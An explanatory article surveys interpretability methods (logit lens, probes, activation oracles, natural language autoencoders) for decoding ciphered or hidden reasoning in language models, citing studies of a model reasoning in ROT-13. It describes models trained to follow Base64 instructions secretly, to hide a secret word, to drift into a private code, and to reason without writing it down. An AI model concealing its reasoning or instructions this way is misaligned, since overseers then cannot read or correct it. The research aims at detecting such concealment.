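When several translations fit every use of a word, the model's activations may show which one is right. To use an unreadable sequence, a model has to convert it into a form its later layers can use. For example, "Nyonal" is "Albany" with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. If a model reads "Nyonal" and then answers a question about the capital of New York, the network must have linked the string to what it learned about Albany. Most of that learning came from ordinary text, so the activations for "Nyonal" may resemble those for "Albany". A model that writes in code has to do the reverse, selecting a word before it can spell it in code.

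The usable content need not match any English word, though, and this limits some methods of reading activations more than others.

### The logit lens

A model normally computes its scores for the next token from the vector at the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final steps to a vector *h* from an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

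Here "norm" rescales the vector, and the matrix W holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The method converts one activation vector into a probability for every token. It needs no training because W is already part of the model.

Suppose a model is about to write "Nyonal", a coded spelling of "Albany", starting with the token "Ny". If we compare only the tokens "Albany" and "Ny", a middle layer might give them scores of 3 and 1, so the lens would show "Albany" with a probability of 0.88. By the last layer the scores might be 1 and 4, so the model would write "Ny" with a probability of 0.95. The lens would therefore show the plain word before later layers replace it with the coded spelling.

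The lens works only if the middle layers represent words in much the same way as the last layer does. It also names one token at a time, so it can miss a phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that proposes whole phrases, computes a direction for each from its text alone, and ranks the phrases by comparing these directions with the activation. Because the proposals come partly from the surrounding text, the researchers check that the ranking depends on the activation. They keep the list of phrases fixed and swap in an activation from elsewhere, which should change the ranking.

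### Reasoning in a cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested the lens on a model that reasons in ROT-13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places, turning "Albany" into "Nyonal". They first asked four open models to reason in ROT-13, but none could do so legibly. They then collected ordinary responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, converted the reasoning but not the final answers into ROT-13, and trained the model on about 85,500 of these examples.

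The test had 50 questions, each about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For example, when a question described the first American woman in space, the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It gave the expected answer 72% of the time. Its ciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small misspellings.

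The 72% is approximate because the answer key has at least eight wrong birthplaces. Two questions, for example, list Elizabeth Blackwell's birthplace as New York, but she was born in England. These errors don't affect the decoding test, which only required recovering what the model had written, true or not.

The decoding had five steps:

1. Run the model on a question and store its activations for every token of the ciphered reasoning.
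2. Apply the logit lens at layer 58 of 80 and take the most likely token at each position.
3. Drop repeated words and any token whose score falls below a threshold.
4. Tell Llama-8B, a smaller model, that the result is a corrupted transcript and ask it to reconstruct the original.
5. Have Llama-70B grade the reconstruction from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning.

A ciphered word usually takes several tokens, and the lens can show the same English word at each one, so the third step removes repeats. For a question about the US president in 1905, the result included "next need find out where Roosevelt was born". Small words are missing, but a person can follow the argument.

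Fang and Marks chart the grades without listing the values. Reconstructions from layer 58 received much higher grades than those from layer 40, where the lens produced mostly fragments. Averaging the scores over several layers around 58 hardly helped, while the threshold gave a clear improvement. For comparison, they graded the raw cipher and pairs of transcripts from different questions.

Those comparisons don't rule out that Llama-8B could write a similar paragraph from the question alone, since all the questions have the same form and it can probably answer many of them. Giving it only the question would show how much the activations added.

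One example shows how Llama-8B's own knowledge can get into the translation. The question was about the Secretary of State in 2009.

| Stage | Extract |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, deciphered | "Hillary Clinton was the Secretary of State during that time" |
| Logit lens | "Cond Obama Cond ary Clinton served Secretary State during time" |
| Reconstruction by Llama-8B | "Condoleezza Rice was the Secretary of State during that time" |

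The written reasoning never mentions Condoleezza Rice. She held the post until 20 January 2009, so "Cond" may reflect an alternative that the model considered but didn't write, or it may be a lens error. Llama-8B expanded the fragment into her full name and added that she served under George W. Bush, although the lens output named Barack Obama. In the example about Sally Ride, Llama-8B added that she was born in 1951, which appears in neither the model's reasoning nor the lens output. Because the year is correct, checking the translation for factual errors would not reveal that Llama-8B had added it.

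### What the cipher leaves untested

Fang and Marks call their method fully unsupervised. The decoding steps do not use the key, but they chose layer 58 because the lens output matched the known English best there. Someone with an unknown code would have no English to compare the output with, but could still try every layer and keep the most coherent output. That might have led to layer 58 here too.

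ROT-13 is also a very easy code. Each letter always becomes the same other letter, each coded word stands for one English word, and digits and punctuation don't change. The model learned the code from its own earlier reasoning, through a small correction to its weights that left W unchanged. Fang and Marks suggest this may have preserved much of the original model's internal activity. The model could then have kept representing its reasoning in English and converted each word to ROT-13 only in the last layers.

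A code that develops during reinforcement learning could be more complex, with activations that are less like those for English. Familiar words with new meanings would also be hard to translate. If the lens returned "seat" for the "seat" in Claude Mythos 5's card puzzle, or "watchers" for o3's "watchers", it would not show what the word meant to the model.

### Intermediate results at filler positions

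The lens can also recover results from positions where the text has no content. *Reading Between the Dots* applies it to the rows of dots that help DeepSeek V3 with some calculations. The paper considers only number tokens and measures how often, across every layer and dot, the most likely number exactly matches the intermediate result the problem requires.

When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, both numbers and their sum showed up at ten dots between the question and the answer. Without the dots, the sum was easy to read at the answer position, but the two numbers were faint.

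The researchers also compared how the model solved 500 systems of equations when it answered immediately, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning. With the dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more positions for its usual single-pass computation, without turning it into a step-by-step derivation.

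This search was easier than decoding an unknown language because the researchers knew which numbers to look for. The lens alone also can't show that the model used those numbers. Better evidence of that comes from the experiment in which copying stored values from one problem's dots to another's moved the second problem's answer towards the first's.

### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates one chosen quantity from the model's activations. To build one that estimates how many times a word is repeated, researchers run the model on texts where they know the count, record a vector of activations *h* for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* comes close to the true count. They then test the formula on new texts. Because a probe estimates only the quantity it was built for, it cannot reveal a meaning that nobody thought to test for.

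Fang and Marks made probes for people and states differently. For Sally Ride, they recorded the model's activations after her name in plain English and subtracted its activations for random words, which left a direction associated with her. They then measured how closely the activations during the ciphered reasoning pointed in that direction. The match was closest near coded mentions of her name, and this effect was weaker in a control with random alignment.

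These probes were built only from English text, so they could not have learned the cipher. Their success suggests that the model represents a name similarly whether it is written plainly or in code. The difference from the control was greatest around layer 20, far earlier than the lens's best layer. This may be because the lens can only identify a concept once the concept's vector resembles an output token's vector.

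A probe can also find information that the model does not use, as it did with some counts of repeated items. Fang and Marks did not check whether the model used what their probes found. They could have replaced the direction for Sally Ride with the one for Neil Armstrong, who was born in Ohio, and checked whether the answer changed from Sacramento to Columbus. They would also have needed to show that a random change of the same size had less effect, since any large disturbance can alter an answer.

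### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers can also train a language model to read activations and reply in ordinary sentences. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of questions so that they could answer new kinds. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h*, near the start of the network:

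h(new) = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The last term has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so activations of different sizes are all added at the same relative strength. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations.

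One test came close to translating unreadable text. A version of Llama-3.3-70B received extra instructions in Base64 and had learned to follow them secretly. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation-based method. In another test, a model gave hints about a secret word it had learned never to state. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, prompting the model to reveal its secret worked better than the oracle.

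An oracle can sometimes answer correctly by recovering the input text from the activations and working from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Coded text is a particular problem because an oracle that recovers a Base64 string might decode it itself, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model under study had decoded it. One control would be to give the oracle activations from a model that cannot read Base64. If the oracle still identified the instructions, it must have done the decoding itself.

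Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion by asking about facts that were absent from the input. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle about things such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with a fully trained one. The untrained oracle provides a baseline because guessing a common answer, such as pizza, would probably be right for some of the people. The improvement shows that the trained oracles extracted something from the activations, but they were still wrong most of the time. They had not been trained to express uncertainty, so they often gave a definite answer when guessing.

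### Descriptions that need no questions

An oracle depends on someone asking a useful question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that describes an activation without a specific question. It uses two modified copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so the training needs no labels for what an activation means.

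The team measures success by comparing the reconstruction *ĥ* with the average activation *h̄*:

score = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could invent a private code, as other agents have, because training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. To check whether any code remained, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the text's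 ordinary meaning.

The method had an early success with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and in one prompt they did so even before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

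### When a description only sounds right

Descriptions of activations also contain many false claims. One description, produced from a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These checks used readable text, where a judge could compare each claim with the original. They do not measure how often a description is wrong about the model's thinking, or about a code that nobody can read. About 95% of the training text was ordinary documents, so activations from a notation like the card puzzle's might differ from those the verbalizer was trained on.

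Researchers disagree about whether training for reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, though one score rose only from 83% to 86%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the proportion of plausible descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. When the researchers started with implausible descriptions instead, the proportion rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. These results suggest that plausibility comes mainly from the examples used at the start, although this may not hold for larger systems.

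*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the related objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. The words "Korean history" might distinguish one activation from others, but a reader would still not know what the model was about to do with that information.

Tests with known answers need to rule out answers the model would give anyway. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test on English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of its activations. If the model can name the language just as well from the essay, the descriptions have not revealed anything hidden.

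A more direct test is to edit a description and feed it back to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the next line with that word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to that activation. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

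The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the change may simply have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not name the expected choice. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always chose an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, more so than a random change to the activation did. However, small changes to the prompt could also alter the original behaviour.

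None of these controls shows that a method tuned on one code will work on another. To test this, researchers could choose the layer, threshold and prompts using ROT-13, then apply them unchanged to a code that emerged during reinforcement learning. If the method failed, the reason might be that the new text carries no message. Researchers would also have to swap the text's tokens between problems to find out whether it carries one.

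Even a perfect translation of the text would leave out some of the model's reasoning, because recent models can do more of it without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. The tests were done for the UK AI Security Institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).
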